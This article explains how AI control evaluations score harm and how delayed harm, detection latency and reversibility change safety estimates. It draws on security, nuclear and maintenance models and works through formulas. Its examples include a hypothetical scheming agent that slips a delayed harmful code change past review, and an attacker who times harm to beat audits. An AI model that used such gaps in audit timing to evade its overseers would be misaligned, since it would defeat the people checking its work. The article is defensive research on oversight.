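# How delayed harm, detection latency and reversibility change AI control safety estimates

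## What does a control evaluation count as a loss?

AI control is the area of AI safety research on how to use an AI model safely when nobody can be sure of its intentions. The problem has become practical because companies now run models as *agents*, which write code, operate computer systems and send messages for hours with little supervision. A *control evaluation* is a test that assumes a model may be trying to cause harm and measures how often the safeguards would fail to stop it. The test yields a *safety estimate*, which here means the probability that an attempted attack ends in lasting harm, so a lower estimate is better.

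The safety estimate depends on what the testers record as a loss. Some harmful actions do damage immediately, while others have no effect for days or months, during which someone may find and reverse them. A control evaluation usually stops before that period begins.

### Control arguments and safety cases

Control evaluations supply evidence for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The method comes from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers and hospitals have since adopted it.

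Much of the later work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances, perhaps because he is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he would leave the diamond alone even if nothing stopped him from taking it. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the word of a credible security manager, who represents a trusted AI advisor.

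Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments, and later to the other two kinds, as models became more capable. Inability arguments already face objections. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists objections to that argument, including that the deployment environment can supply part of what the model lacks, for example through information in its prompt. That is one review of one case, but any developer that cannot show its model is incapable of harm has to rest more of its argument on the safeguards.

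Safety cases for AI are still immature. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but that adoption remains limited and experts disagree about how well the method suits general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration.

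In engineering, a safety case follows a system from design until decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Delayed harm, such as a fault that surfaces weeks after an agent finished its work, falls in the part of the system's life that these cases cover least.

### The number and its limits

A control argument, in Clymer and colleagues' standard form, is the claim that certain measures restrict the AI system and that neither the system nor its users can evade them to cause an unacceptable outcome. To test this claim, developers assume that some models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, then works out what those strategies might be and checks whether the measures stop them.

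The result is therefore conditional on an attempt. If a red team makes 500 attempts, ten get through, and all ten count as lasting harm, the safety estimate is 2%. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for a whole safety case on a different quantity, the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment (their example is 0.1%). To estimate that probability from the 2%, a developer would also need to know how likely the model is to attempt an attack, how many opportunities it would have, and how severe the result would be.

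Timing aside, a control evaluation can underestimate risk because the red team may be worse at attacking than the model is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a model that exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a security test. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. A weak red team would similarly miss attacks that the model could carry out.

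The other weakness is sample size. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kaur (2026) calculates this limit for safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and finds that current ones are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Her calculation assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. An attacker who waits for the right moment would make the trials less independent, so the evidence may well be weaker than she calculates.

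### The immediate-loss assumption

A *successful attack* is a harmful action that gets past every check operating before or during it. Under the usual scoring, the run ends there and testers record a loss. The *immediate-loss assumption* is the scoring rule that treats every successful attack as instant and irreversible harm.

The name describes a scoring habit, and Clymer and colleagues do not use it. But their standard control argument has the same structure. It goes directly from evading the safeguards to causing the unacceptable outcome, with no step in between where anyone notices or repairs anything. Elsewhere in the same paper, they do allow for time when they discuss models that only pretend to be safe. There they accept an argument that developers would identify and contain the pretence before it led to catastrophe. A control argument could logically make the same allowance.

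There are good reasons for leaving it out. The most practical is that a script can check for success at the end of each run by looking for the harmful change in the test environment. Testers can then do thousands of runs without asking an expert to judge each one.

Automatic scoring also makes runs comparable. If the score included a later review by staff, two sets of safeguards might score differently only because of who was on duty and how carefully they read.

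The rule also means that testers don't have to make a forecast. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations measure existing systems on stand-in tasks and predict future capabilities poorly. Their argument is about what later models will be able to do, but predicting what an organisation will notice next month also goes beyond the data. Longer tests help only a little. In 2026, OpenAI wrote about long-running models that an evaluation is most useful when its runs are as long as those in real deployment. Even a run of that length ends when the agent stops working, which may be well before anyone is harmed.

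Finally, the immediate-loss assumption looks cautious because it adds a worst-case assumption about the aftermath of an attack to the worst-case assumptions about the attacker already used in control arguments. Whether it is cautious depends on how people use the resulting estimate.

The drawback is that the estimate ignores much of what developers do to protect themselves. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers can monitor the hardware, the requests that a model receives, its internal computations, its written reasoning and its outputs. When a monitor raises a warning, they can block or modify the output, trigger a failsafe, or hand control to a person. They can also log the event, which stops nothing at the time but lets somebody investigate later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that serve a similar mix of purposes, so that if one fails,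 another may prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff so they can intervene.

Under the immediate-loss assumption, only prevention improves the safety estimate. Two companies with identical checks on what an agent may do would get the same estimate, even if one reviewed all of its agents' work every night and the other never looked at it again.

### A harmful change, from Monday to the injury

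To see what the estimate omits, suppose an agent at a software company adds a harmful change to a program on Monday, and the change passes every check. The company ships the program on Thursday. Two weeks later, the change takes effect and hurts customers.

An evaluation with immediate-loss scoring would record a loss on Monday, 17 days before the injury. The table shows one way those days might go, using invented dates for discovery and repair. The company could easily do better or worse.

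| Day | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, day 0 | The agent adds the harmful change | The action; the successful attack is complete |
| Thursday, day 3 | The company ships the program | Copies are now outside the company |
| Tuesday, day 8 | A reviewer finds the change | Detection |
| Friday, day 11 | Every customer has a repaired version | End of the response |
| Thursday, day 17 | The change would have hurt its first customer | The point of irreversibility |

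*Time to irreversibility* is the time from the harmful action to the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo its harm, which is 17 days in the example. *Detection latency* is the time from the harmful action to its discovery by someone able to respond, here eight days. If a contractor notices something odd on day 5 but has nobody to tell, that does not count as discovery. *Response time* is the time from discovery until staff have contained or undone the harm, here three days.

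The reviewer found the change through a *retrospective audit*, a review of actions an agent has already taken. The staff responded in part with a *rollback*, which returns a system to its state before the harmful action. If the audit had taken place on Wednesday, rolling back the company's own code would have been enough. By day 8 the staff also had to reach every customer. Shipping the program made the response slower and more expensive, although the harm could still be reversed.

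The outcome in the table is a *rescue*, in which somebody finds a successful attack and undoes it before its harm becomes irreversible. A rescue is possible only if discovery and response together take no longer than the time available.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through almost the same situation in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write some of the software for its robots, which work alongside people. In the draft, the company committed to shutting the agent down once staff had confirmed that it was scheming. The team then challenged this commitment because the agent's code could reach a product before the shutdown.

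Barrett and colleagues' main answer was to hold all of the agent's code until it had passed review. For problems discovered later, they added a quarantine, in which staff trace everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean, remove it from every build and check it again. Code that has already shipped to customers is harder to deal with because shutting the agent down doesn't remove it, so a confirmed detection also triggers an audit of every affected product and, if necessary, a recall. They list any risk that these measures don't eliminate as a remaining risk. The exercise shows which steps a company would have to plan for, but not how long they would take, because the new controls were never put into practice.

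Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces in its monitoring. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 30 minutes for an alert start when the concern surfaces, which may be long after the harmful action, so this target limits only the last part of detection latency. A pause stops the agent from doing more but doesn't undo existing damage. The company in the example could meet both targets on day 8 and still have three days of work left.

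The point at which harm becomes irreversible can also be blurred. An injury is final, but many other harms can be reversed with enough money or effort. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Anyone who puts a date on irreversibility must similarly decide whether to count harm that is extremely costly to reverse. For example, a recall that would bankrupt the company is possible in principle, but it would be odd to count on it.

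### Three meanings of "delayed harm"

In the software example, *the effect starts late*. No customer is harmed for 17 days, and then the harm comes all at once. A repair on day 16 prevents all of it, but a repair on day 18 is too late for the first victim, so it makes sense to speak of a single deadline.

In other cases *the effect grows slowly*. Suppose that the agent's change overcharges every customer by a few pence a day, starting on Monday. The harm begins immediately, and there is no single deadline for catching it. Each day of delay adds to the loss, and an audit in the second week stops the growth but doesn't undo the loss so far. Counting each attack as either rescued or unrescued would work badly here, because nearly every attack would be partly rescued.

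Sometimes *the effect is immediate but people can repair it*. If the agent deletes a customer database at noon on Monday, the company loses the data immediately but may still restore it from a backup on Tuesday. The severity of the harm depends on whether the backup exists and works, and on how long the company can manage without the data. Calling this harm "delayed" is misleading, because it has already happened and only its permanence is uncertain.

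A single action can do more than one of these things, so *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the harm from an agent's action into a reversible and an irreversible part. This split is useful for the deleted database, where the records are restored on Tuesday but a customer who needed them on Monday afternoon has already gone without them.

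## When is there still time to undo a successful attack?

Defenders have to finish their response before the harm becomes irreversible, and computer security has had a rule for this since the 1990s. In *Time-based security explained*, Winn Schwartau (1998) proposed measuring network security in units of time, and he published a book on the idea in 1999.

### Protection, detection and reaction

Schwartau thought that companies relied too much on barriers such as firewalls, because nobody could say how long a barrier would hold against a new kind of attack. Defenders could, however, time how long they took to notice an intruder and to do something about it. He called a system secure if

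P > D + R

where P is the time for which the protection holds the attacker up, D is the time that detection takes and R is the time that the reaction takes. A vault that takes an hour to cut open is secure if the alarm sounds and the police arrive within the hour.

Schwartau's main example is a jewellery shop. The window breaks at the first blow of a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second. Calling the police, checking that the call looks real and sending a car then take 20 seconds each, and the car takes one to four minutes to arrive. The robbers allow themselves two minutes, so Schwartau sets R at 120 seconds, which makes D + R 121 seconds. The shop fails the test, and the 121 seconds become its *exposure time*, during which the robbers can take what they like. The owner can at least estimate how much jewellery they could take in that time and insure it.

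The 120 seconds are the fastest reaction his list of steps allows. If the car takes four minutes, the reaction takes 300 seconds and the exposure time is 301. The robbers can reasonably plan on the shorter figure, but an owner who did the same would underestimate the possible loss.

Schwartau also gives the example of a computer network that detects an intrusion in ten seconds. He allows two minutes to notify the staff, five minutes for someone to reach a place where they can act and two minutes for the repair, for a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Detection takes less than 2% of that time, so a faster detector would hardly help. He adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. He considered reaction the most critical part of security and the one that companies overlooked.

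### The condition for an AI agent

In a control evaluation, a successful attack has already passed every barrier, so P in Schwartau's sense has run out. Any time that remains comes from the delay before the harm is final. The condition for a rescue is therefore

time to irreversibility > detection latency + response time.

In the software company example, 17 days is more than eight plus three, so the staff had six days to spare. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the time to irreversibility is zero, so no detector is fast enough.

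In a shop robbery, the police only have to interrupt the robbers, who are still there when they arrive. An AI agent may have finished its attack long before anyone looks, in which case staff have to repair what it did, which will usually take longer than stopping it.

Engineers apply the same condition to dangerous machinery. In cars, the time available is called the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar et al., 2024) gives the ISO 26262 safety standard's definition of this interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. Carmakers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but the paper reports that they still rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. Deciding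 when an agent's harm becomes irreversible is likely to require at least as much judgement.

Chemical plants have a similar quantity called *process safety time*. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, calculated it for part of a plant that makes para-xylene. In one simulation they cut off the refrigerant, and the temperature at a compressor rose from its normal 62°C. The alarm was set to sound at 80°C and the design limit was 120°C, so the operator had only as long as the temperature took to rise from one to the other. They did the same for a rise in pressure and a fall in liquid level. Industry guidance says that an operator needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In all three cases the plant would have reached its limit well before then, and Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as an independent layer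 of protection.

A plant's designers don't rely on an alarm that comes too late, even though it might occasionally help. By the same standard, an audit of an AI agent should get no credit in a safety estimate if it usually finishes after the harm can no longer be undone, however thorough it is.

It also matters when the clock starts. The standard definition of process safety time starts at the failure, while Akintoye and Harrow start at the alarm. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic shutdown systems, also starts at the alarm, because engineers may not be able to tell when the original failure began. Either choice works if the time available and the time needed are measured from the same point. By the time of the alarm, the detection latency has already been used up, so only the response time should be compared with the time left. In the software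 example, counting the full 17 days from the day of discovery would overstate the time left by eight days.

Dearden also discusses a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. The margin allows for equipment slowing down as it ages, for example when valves begin to stick. He calculates that it would cover a response that took about 7% longer each year for ten years. Nobody has a comparable figure for the staff and software that respond to AI incidents, but a company that met the condition with an hour to spare in last year's drill may no longer meet it.

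### Why comparing averages misleads

Each of the three times is a distribution rather than a fixed number. A harmful change may take effect in a day or in a year. A reviewer may find it the same afternoon or never, and repairs take longer at weekends. Whether the attack can be undone in time depends on how the three times combine in a particular case.

Sandia Laboratories built this into a method for nuclear sites in the 1970s. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, describe how to estimate the chance that guards interrupt a saboteur. The method treats the saboteur's remaining time and the guards' response time as random. In their example, the saboteur crosses a fence and an open area, then breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera outside has a 30% chance of detecting him, and a sensor on each door has a 97% chance.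 An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they take four minutes on average to respond.

When the sensor on the first door activates, the saboteur needs another 3.6 minutes on average. The guards take longer than that on average, but they would still arrive in time in about 13% of cases, because the saboteur is sometimes slow and the guards are sometimes fast. The sensor on the second door is practically useless because it activates when he needs only about six more seconds.

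The overall chance of interrupting the saboteur is only 35%, even though two of the three sensors almost never miss. Bennett and Sasser change one input at a time. Raising the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% raises the chance to 75%, because the camera is the only sensor that gives the guards enough time. Halving the guards' response time to two minutes raises it to 91%, because the sensor on the first door then gives them enough time too. A company choosing between a better audit and a faster recall procedure would need to make the same comparison with its own numbers.

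The times in that example vary by only a few seconds or tens of seconds, whereas the time it takes to discover a computer intrusion can vary from hours to years. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined a public database of security breaches and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software with an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days, but the range ran from ten hours to six years, and the victims had discovered about 72% of the attacks before the average was reached. They discovered about a third within 60 days. If the harm became final on day 60, the average would suggest that discovery always came too late, when in fact a third of the attacks would have come to light in time. (Farhang and Grossklags suspect that the incident date recorded for the six-year case is really the date of its discovery, and most of the incidents in the database had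 no exact discovery time at all.)

Average detection latency can also make a company look safer than it is. Suppose reviewers at the software company find nine out of ten harmful changes after two days and the tenth after 62 days. The average is eight days, as in the original example, so with three days to respond, they seem to have six days to spare. But the tenth change hurts customers for weeks before anyone finds it.

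The times also influence each other. Bennett and Sasser assume that the saboteur's remaining time and the guards' response time are independent, which is reasonable when the guards drive the same road whatever he does. With software, late detection tends to slow the response, because the change has had time to spread to more products and customers. Long detection latencies would then often come with long response times, and more attempts to undo an attack would fail than a calculation with independent times predicts. An attacker who chooses which harm to cause, and when, could make the times even less favourable.

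### The steps of a rescue

The table divides a rescue into six steps, which different people may have to carry out, and gives one way each could fail at the software company. The first two steps make up the detection latency, and the other four make up the response time.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Notice the action | No reviewer opens the file that the agent changed |
| Recognise it as harmful | A reviewer reads the change and takes it for a harmless tidying of the code |
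| Find everything affected | Staff overlook a second product that contains the same code |
| Decide what to do | Nobody on duty has the authority to recall a product |
| Contain the harm | Staff correct the program, but the agent is still running and adds the change again |
| Restore a safe state | Some customers never install the repaired version |

Any one of these failures is enough for the change to hurt somebody on day 17, even if the staff did everything else perfectly. If six steps each worked 95% of the time, independently, all six would succeed in only about 74% of cases.

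The steps don't have to happen in this order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and points out that a warning can trigger an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown before anyone understands the problem. This limits further damage while staff investigate, but they still have to complete the other steps before the deadline.

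Harm can grow while an agent investigates the problem. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for agents that clean up after an incident, with a separate score for how quickly they contain it. An agent scores poorly if it runs several diagnostic tools before closing a malicious connection, because threats such as ransomware can escalate within seconds or minutes. Like OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts, this score doesn't count the time before the harm is discovered.

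*AIR* (2026) automates most of the steps for agents built on language models. After each action, the system checks the state of the environment against a set of rules. If it detects an incident, the agent follows the matching rule's instructions to contain the harm and restore a safe configuration. The agent then writes a new rule to check future plans for the same kind of incident. Checking after each action could bring detection latency close to zero for harm that is visible as soon as the action is complete, but it might miss a change to a program that has no effect for 17 days. And since a control evaluation treats the agent as a possible attacker, the agent's own repairs shouldn't count towards a rescue unless something else verifies them.

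For the decision step, Schwartau recommended that companies agree in advance how staff should respond to each kind of alarm, and get management to approve the policy. He had seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

Finding everything affected requires records kept from the beginning. In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues drafted for the fictional robot company, the quarantine uses a log linking every piece of the agent's code to an approved request. To test the procedure, they say the company should set off a real alarm, time how long the agent takes to stop, check whether the quarantine caught everything it should have, and count how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. They list the results as evidence still to be gathered.

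### When no single decision matters much

Another approach is to arrange the work so that the company can tolerate any harm an agent might do before anyone corrects it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, formally described this *low-stakes* setting in 2021. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. This requires, among other things, that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people.

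In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions one after another. The *utility* U[t](y) measures how well things are expected to go overall if the AI gives output y at step t and is *aligned* at every later step, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) is an upper limit on the difference in utility between any two outputs at a single step, so one bad decision can lower utility by at most ρ. The *latency* k is the number of steps before correction takes effect. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k.

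U[t] is calculated assuming good behaviour from the next step on, so it already includes any repairs an aligned AI would make later. If an aligned AI could fix a mistake tomorrow for $50, the loss from that mistake is $50 plus any harm it does before then. If nobody can repair the mistake, the loss is the full damage.

The same assumption lets us add up the losses. Each bad decision loses at most ρ compared with an aligned one, so k decisions without correction lose at most ρk. Christiano therefore describes ρk as the total damage possible before retraining. If each decision can lose at most $50 and the AI makes 10,000 decisions before correction, the company could lose up to $500,000. That loss might be acceptable to a large bank but could bankrupt a small shop.

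The calculation is useful only if no single decision can do much damage. If one of the 10,000 decisions could destroy records worth $2 million, ρ would be $2 million and the formula would give a useless limit of $20 billion. Before relying on ρk, a company would have to prevent the agent from taking any action that damaging, for example by limiting its spending or withholding permission to delete records.

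The latency is also measured in decisions, whereas the timing condition is measured in days. At 500 decisions a day, 10,000 decisions take 20 days. A company that runs twice as many agents on the same audit schedule doubles its exposure, even though detection takes the same number of days. Barrett and colleagues similarly propose measuring detection latency for one of their checks by the number of code changes the agent submits before the check finds a problem.

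Christiano's goal is for the AI's total utility to stay within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning that the gap is at most some constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as the AI makes more decisions. But it can take a very long time to become small enough to help. If the constant is 1, the bound in the example is no better than assuming a $50 loss on every decision until the AI has made 100 million decisions. After ten billion, it limits the average loss to $5 per decision. For a company planning the next few months, the $500,000 is the more useful number.

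The bound also depends on an assumption about training. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model in many small steps to reduce a measure of its errors. Mathematicians can prove this kind of bound if the measure is *convex*, or shaped like a single bowl, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point. The measures used to train neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expected a similar bound to hold when the model is compared with the best one that training could find. He called this argument heuristic and said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

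He also starts by assuming that developers can calculate the utilities exactly, but concedes that they can't, partly because it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. This matters a great deal for delayed harm, because retraining can discourage only what somebody has already recognised as harmful. If a company retrains its agent every night but some kinds of harm take a year to surface, the latency for those harms is a year's worth of decisions, and ρk is hundreds of times larger than it would be with a latency of one day.

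Christiano himself warned that low stakes for each decision do not guarantee a good outcome. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the pieces. In terms of the six steps, people would have plenty of time and might notice every action, but would not recognise the harm.

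In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the low-stakes setting to a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can combine. Throughout, they use a debate between AI systems to judge every action, and they retrain the agent every k steps. They check the research paper more extensively because it leaves the data centre and influences people. Buhl and colleagues say this part of their argument fails where even a few errors can cause great harm, because retraining would come too late. They also acknowledge that debate might miss errors that are harmless individually but damaging together, and they were still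 working on a way to catch these.

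## How much does the estimate change when harm is delayed?

The timing condition settles whether staff could undo one particular attack. A safety estimate covers many attacks, so it needs the proportion that staff would undo in time. The adjusted estimate is

probability of lasting harm = probability that the attack succeeds × (1 − probability of rescue).

If 10% of attempted attacks succeed and staff prevent lasting harm in 60% of those cases, 4% of attempts end in lasting harm. If loss is assumed to be immediate, the probability of rescue by staff is zero and the estimate is 10%.

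A 2025 study of AI control found different safety results depending on whether the defender lost as soon as the harmful action occurred or had until the end of the task to catch it. Audits after the task would give the defender days or weeks more.

### The parts of a rescue

For a rescue, somebody has to detect the attack, there has to be enough time left to respond, and the repair has to work. The probability of rescue is therefore

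P(detection) × P(enough time, given detection) × P(restoration, given detection in time).

Invented values of 80%, 75% and 90% multiply to give a 54% probability of rescue, so a 10% success rate becomes a 4.6% probability of lasting harm.

The method Bennett and Sasser used for nuclear sites covers delayed harm and detection latency but not reversibility. An auditor who finds the attack in time still needs a working backup to undo it.

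Multiplying three percentages from three separate tests could give the wrong answer, because the factors depend on one another and on how the attack succeeded. An attack that gets past the live checks probably looks harmless, so a reviewer looking for the same signs is likely to miss it too. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on 100 attacks and they find 80. Its live checks stop 90 of the same 100 attacks. If eight of the ten that get through are among the 20 the reviewers missed, the reviewers find only two of those ten. Even if every discovery comes in time and every repair works, the probability of lasting harm is 8%. The company would estimate 2% if it used the reviewers' 80% detection rate across all 100 attacks. Testers should therefore measure detection on successful attacks only.

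Detection also depends on the time available. Weekly auditors get about eight chances to find an attack that stays reversible for two months, but may get none if it becomes irreversible in three days. A harmful change is harder to undo once it has reached customers, so restoration depends on how early auditors find it.

Nuclear engineers were already adjusting failure probabilities this way in the 1980s. Whitehead's (1987) report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, sets out 13 steps for accounting for operators who prevent or limit an accident after equipment has failed. In the last step, the analyst multiplies the original probability of a combination of failures by the probability that the operators do not recover from it.

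In his example, a series of failures leaves a reactor with no way of injecting water, and the combination has a probability of 1.65 in a million. One of the failures is in the circuit that should open a valve. The valve is accessible and has a hand crank, so operators have 80 minutes to open it by hand. If they failed one time in ten (an invented figure), the adjusted probability would be 0.165 in a million.

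Whitehead divides the recovery into diagnosis, when the operators realise that something is wrong and decide what to do, and action, when they do it. The time left for diagnosis is the total time available minus the time the action takes. The same subtraction works for an AI agent. At the software company, the harm became irreversible after 17 days and the response took three, so reviewers had 14 days to find the change. Whitehead's probabilities for diagnosis come from how long crews took in drills with realistic simulated accidents.

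### The delay-time model

Staff at an AI company have no such record, but they can calculate what a given audit schedule should achieve. Maintenance engineers have a standard model for the same problem in machines. A. H. Christer proposed the idea in the 1970s and first used it for buildings, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant. In the model, defects arise at random, and each one causes a failure after a delay unless someone finds and removes it during an inspection first. *Maintenance Scheduling With Delay-time Modelling* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews how engineers use the model to combine repairs after a failure with scheduled preventive maintenance.

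In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wang calls the delay a "window of opportunity" for preventing the failure. Its length depends partly on who is looking. If the bracket holding up a car's exhaust rusts through, the driver gets practically no warning, but a mechanic who looked under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier.

For an AI agent, the defect is the harmful action, the inspection is a retrospective audit, and the failure is the moment the harm becomes irreversible. Engineers measure the delay from when an inspection could first reveal the defect, but time to irreversibility starts at the harmful action. The two are equal if an auditor could recognise the harmful change as soon as the agent makes it. If nobody could recognise it until the program began to behave oddly, the delay would be shorter than the time to irreversibility.

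The model also needs a single deadline for each attack, so it does not suit harm that grows slowly.

### Deriving the share of attacks that still cause lasting harm

Suppose auditors review all of an agent's work every τ days, find every harmful action, and immediately undo any harm that is still reversible. The harm from a successful attack becomes final after a random delay. The simplest assumption is that this delay is *exponential*, so harm that is still reversible today has the same chance of becoming final tomorrow, however long it has lasted. The rate at which harm becomes final, a, is one divided by the mean delay. With a mean of 30 days, a is 1/30 per day, and about 3.3% of the harm that is still reversible becomes final each day.

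*Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance* (Redmond, 1997) derives b, the share of defects that become failures despite inspections, and credits the result to Christer and Waller. For an AI agent, b is the share of successful attacks that still cause lasting harm.

Take an attack that happens w days before the next audit. Its harm becomes final before the audit if the delay is shorter than w, and for an exponential delay the probability of this is

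1 − e^(−aw).

An attack is equally likely to happen at any point between two audits, so w is equally likely to have any value between 0 and τ. To get b, average the probability over all those values:

b = (1/τ) ∫ (1 − e^(−aw)) dw, with w running from 0 to τ.

The integral works out as

b = 1 − (1 − e^(−aτ))/(aτ).

With weekly audits and a mean delay of 30 days, aτ is 7/30, or about 0.233. An attack immediately after an audit has a 21% chance of becoming final before the next one, and this chance falls to almost zero for an attack immediately before an audit. Averaged over the week, the chance is 10.8%.

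When audits are very frequent, b is close to zero, and it approaches one as audits become rare. A company that never audits its agent therefore has the same safety estimate as under the immediate-loss assumption. The formula doesn't include the number of attacks per year, so b, like the success rate, is conditional on an attempt.

Some measured delays do follow the exponential pattern. Wang describes a study of 105 infusion pumps at an English teaching hospital, where an exponential distribution with a mean of about 57 days best fitted the delays between defect and failure. The hospital checked its pumps every six months. If defects arose evenly between checks, the formula implies that about 70% of them would have caused a failure before the next check. Checking every 30 days, which Wang calculated to be cheapest, would reduce this to about 22%. He cautions that the recommended interval depended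 heavily on the cost of a failure, which hospital staff could only guess.

### A worked example

The next table uses a success rate of 10% and a mean delay of 30 days. These are illustrative values that keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements of any AI system.

| Time between audits | Successful attacks that end in lasting harm | Safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 10.8% | 1.1% |
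| 30 days | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| 90 days | 68.3% | 6.8% |

Immediate-loss scoring would give all four audit schedules an estimate of 10%. That would overstate the risk about ninefold for a company with perfect weekly audits. Adjusting for delayed harm lowers the estimate by only about a third for a company that audits every 90 days.

If the delay before harm is exponential with a mean of 30 days, more than a third of successful attacks would still cause lasting harm with audits every 30 days, because the delay is often much shorter than its mean.

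When the interval is short compared with the mean delay, b is roughly half the interval divided by the mean delay. For weekly audits this gives 3.5/30, or 11.7%, a little above the exact 10.8%. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves the remaining risk, but each halving lowers the estimate by less than the one before. Moving from an audit every 30 days to one every week lowers the estimate by 2.6 percentage points and requires about 40 more audits a year. Moving from weekly to daily audits lowers it by another 0.9 points and requires more than 300 additional audits a year.

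The estimate is also sensitive to the mean delay. If the mean were 10 days instead of 30, weekly audits would leave 2.8%, and if it were 90 days they would leave 0.4%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The 1.1% figure for weekly audits depends on three generous assumptions: the auditors find everything, the response takes no time, and no harm is irreversible from the start. Each variant below relaxes one assumption and keeps the other two, again with illustrative numbers.

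*Auditors find half of what is there.* According to Wang, practically none of the case studies with the delay-time model supported the assumption of perfect inspections. Redmond gives a formula for imperfect ones, in which each inspection finds any given defect with probability β (the Greek letter beta), whatever happened at earlier inspections. Auditors discover an attack at the first audit with probability β, at the second with probability (1 − β)β, and so on, provided that the harm is still reversible by then. Adding up these chances gives

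b = 1 − β(1 − e^(−aτ)) / (aτ(1 − (1 − β)e^(−aτ))).

If audits are weekly and each finds half of the successful attacks (β = 0.5), b is 26% and the safety estimate is 2.6%. The auditors catch 74% of successful attacks in time to reverse them, because most stay reversible long enough for a second or third audit.

Inspectors who miss more defects should inspect more often. In one of Redmond's examples, where the mean delay is five units of time, the cheapest interval between inspections is 5.1 units if inspectors find every defect and 4.7 if they find only 70%.

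If the response takes three days, the harm has to stay reversible until three days after the audit. For exponential delays, the chance that it stays reversible for another three days is e^(−3/30), or about 90%, no matter how much time has already passed. The probability of rescue falls from 89% to 81%, and the estimate rises to 1.9%. Even if the company detected every attack instantly, the estimate would still be about 1.0% with a three-day response.

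*One successful attack in ten causes irreversible harm immediately.* Nobody can undo the harm from these attacks, which make up 1% of all attempts. The other nine in ten follow the original calculation, so b becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.108, or about 20%, and the estimate becomes 2.0%. More frequent audits can lower the estimate towards 1% but not below it.

The effect of each change depends on how often the company audits:

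| Assumption changed | Daily | Weekly | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Each audit finds half, independently | 0.5% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Response takes three days | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| One attack in ten is irreversible at once | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 7.1% |

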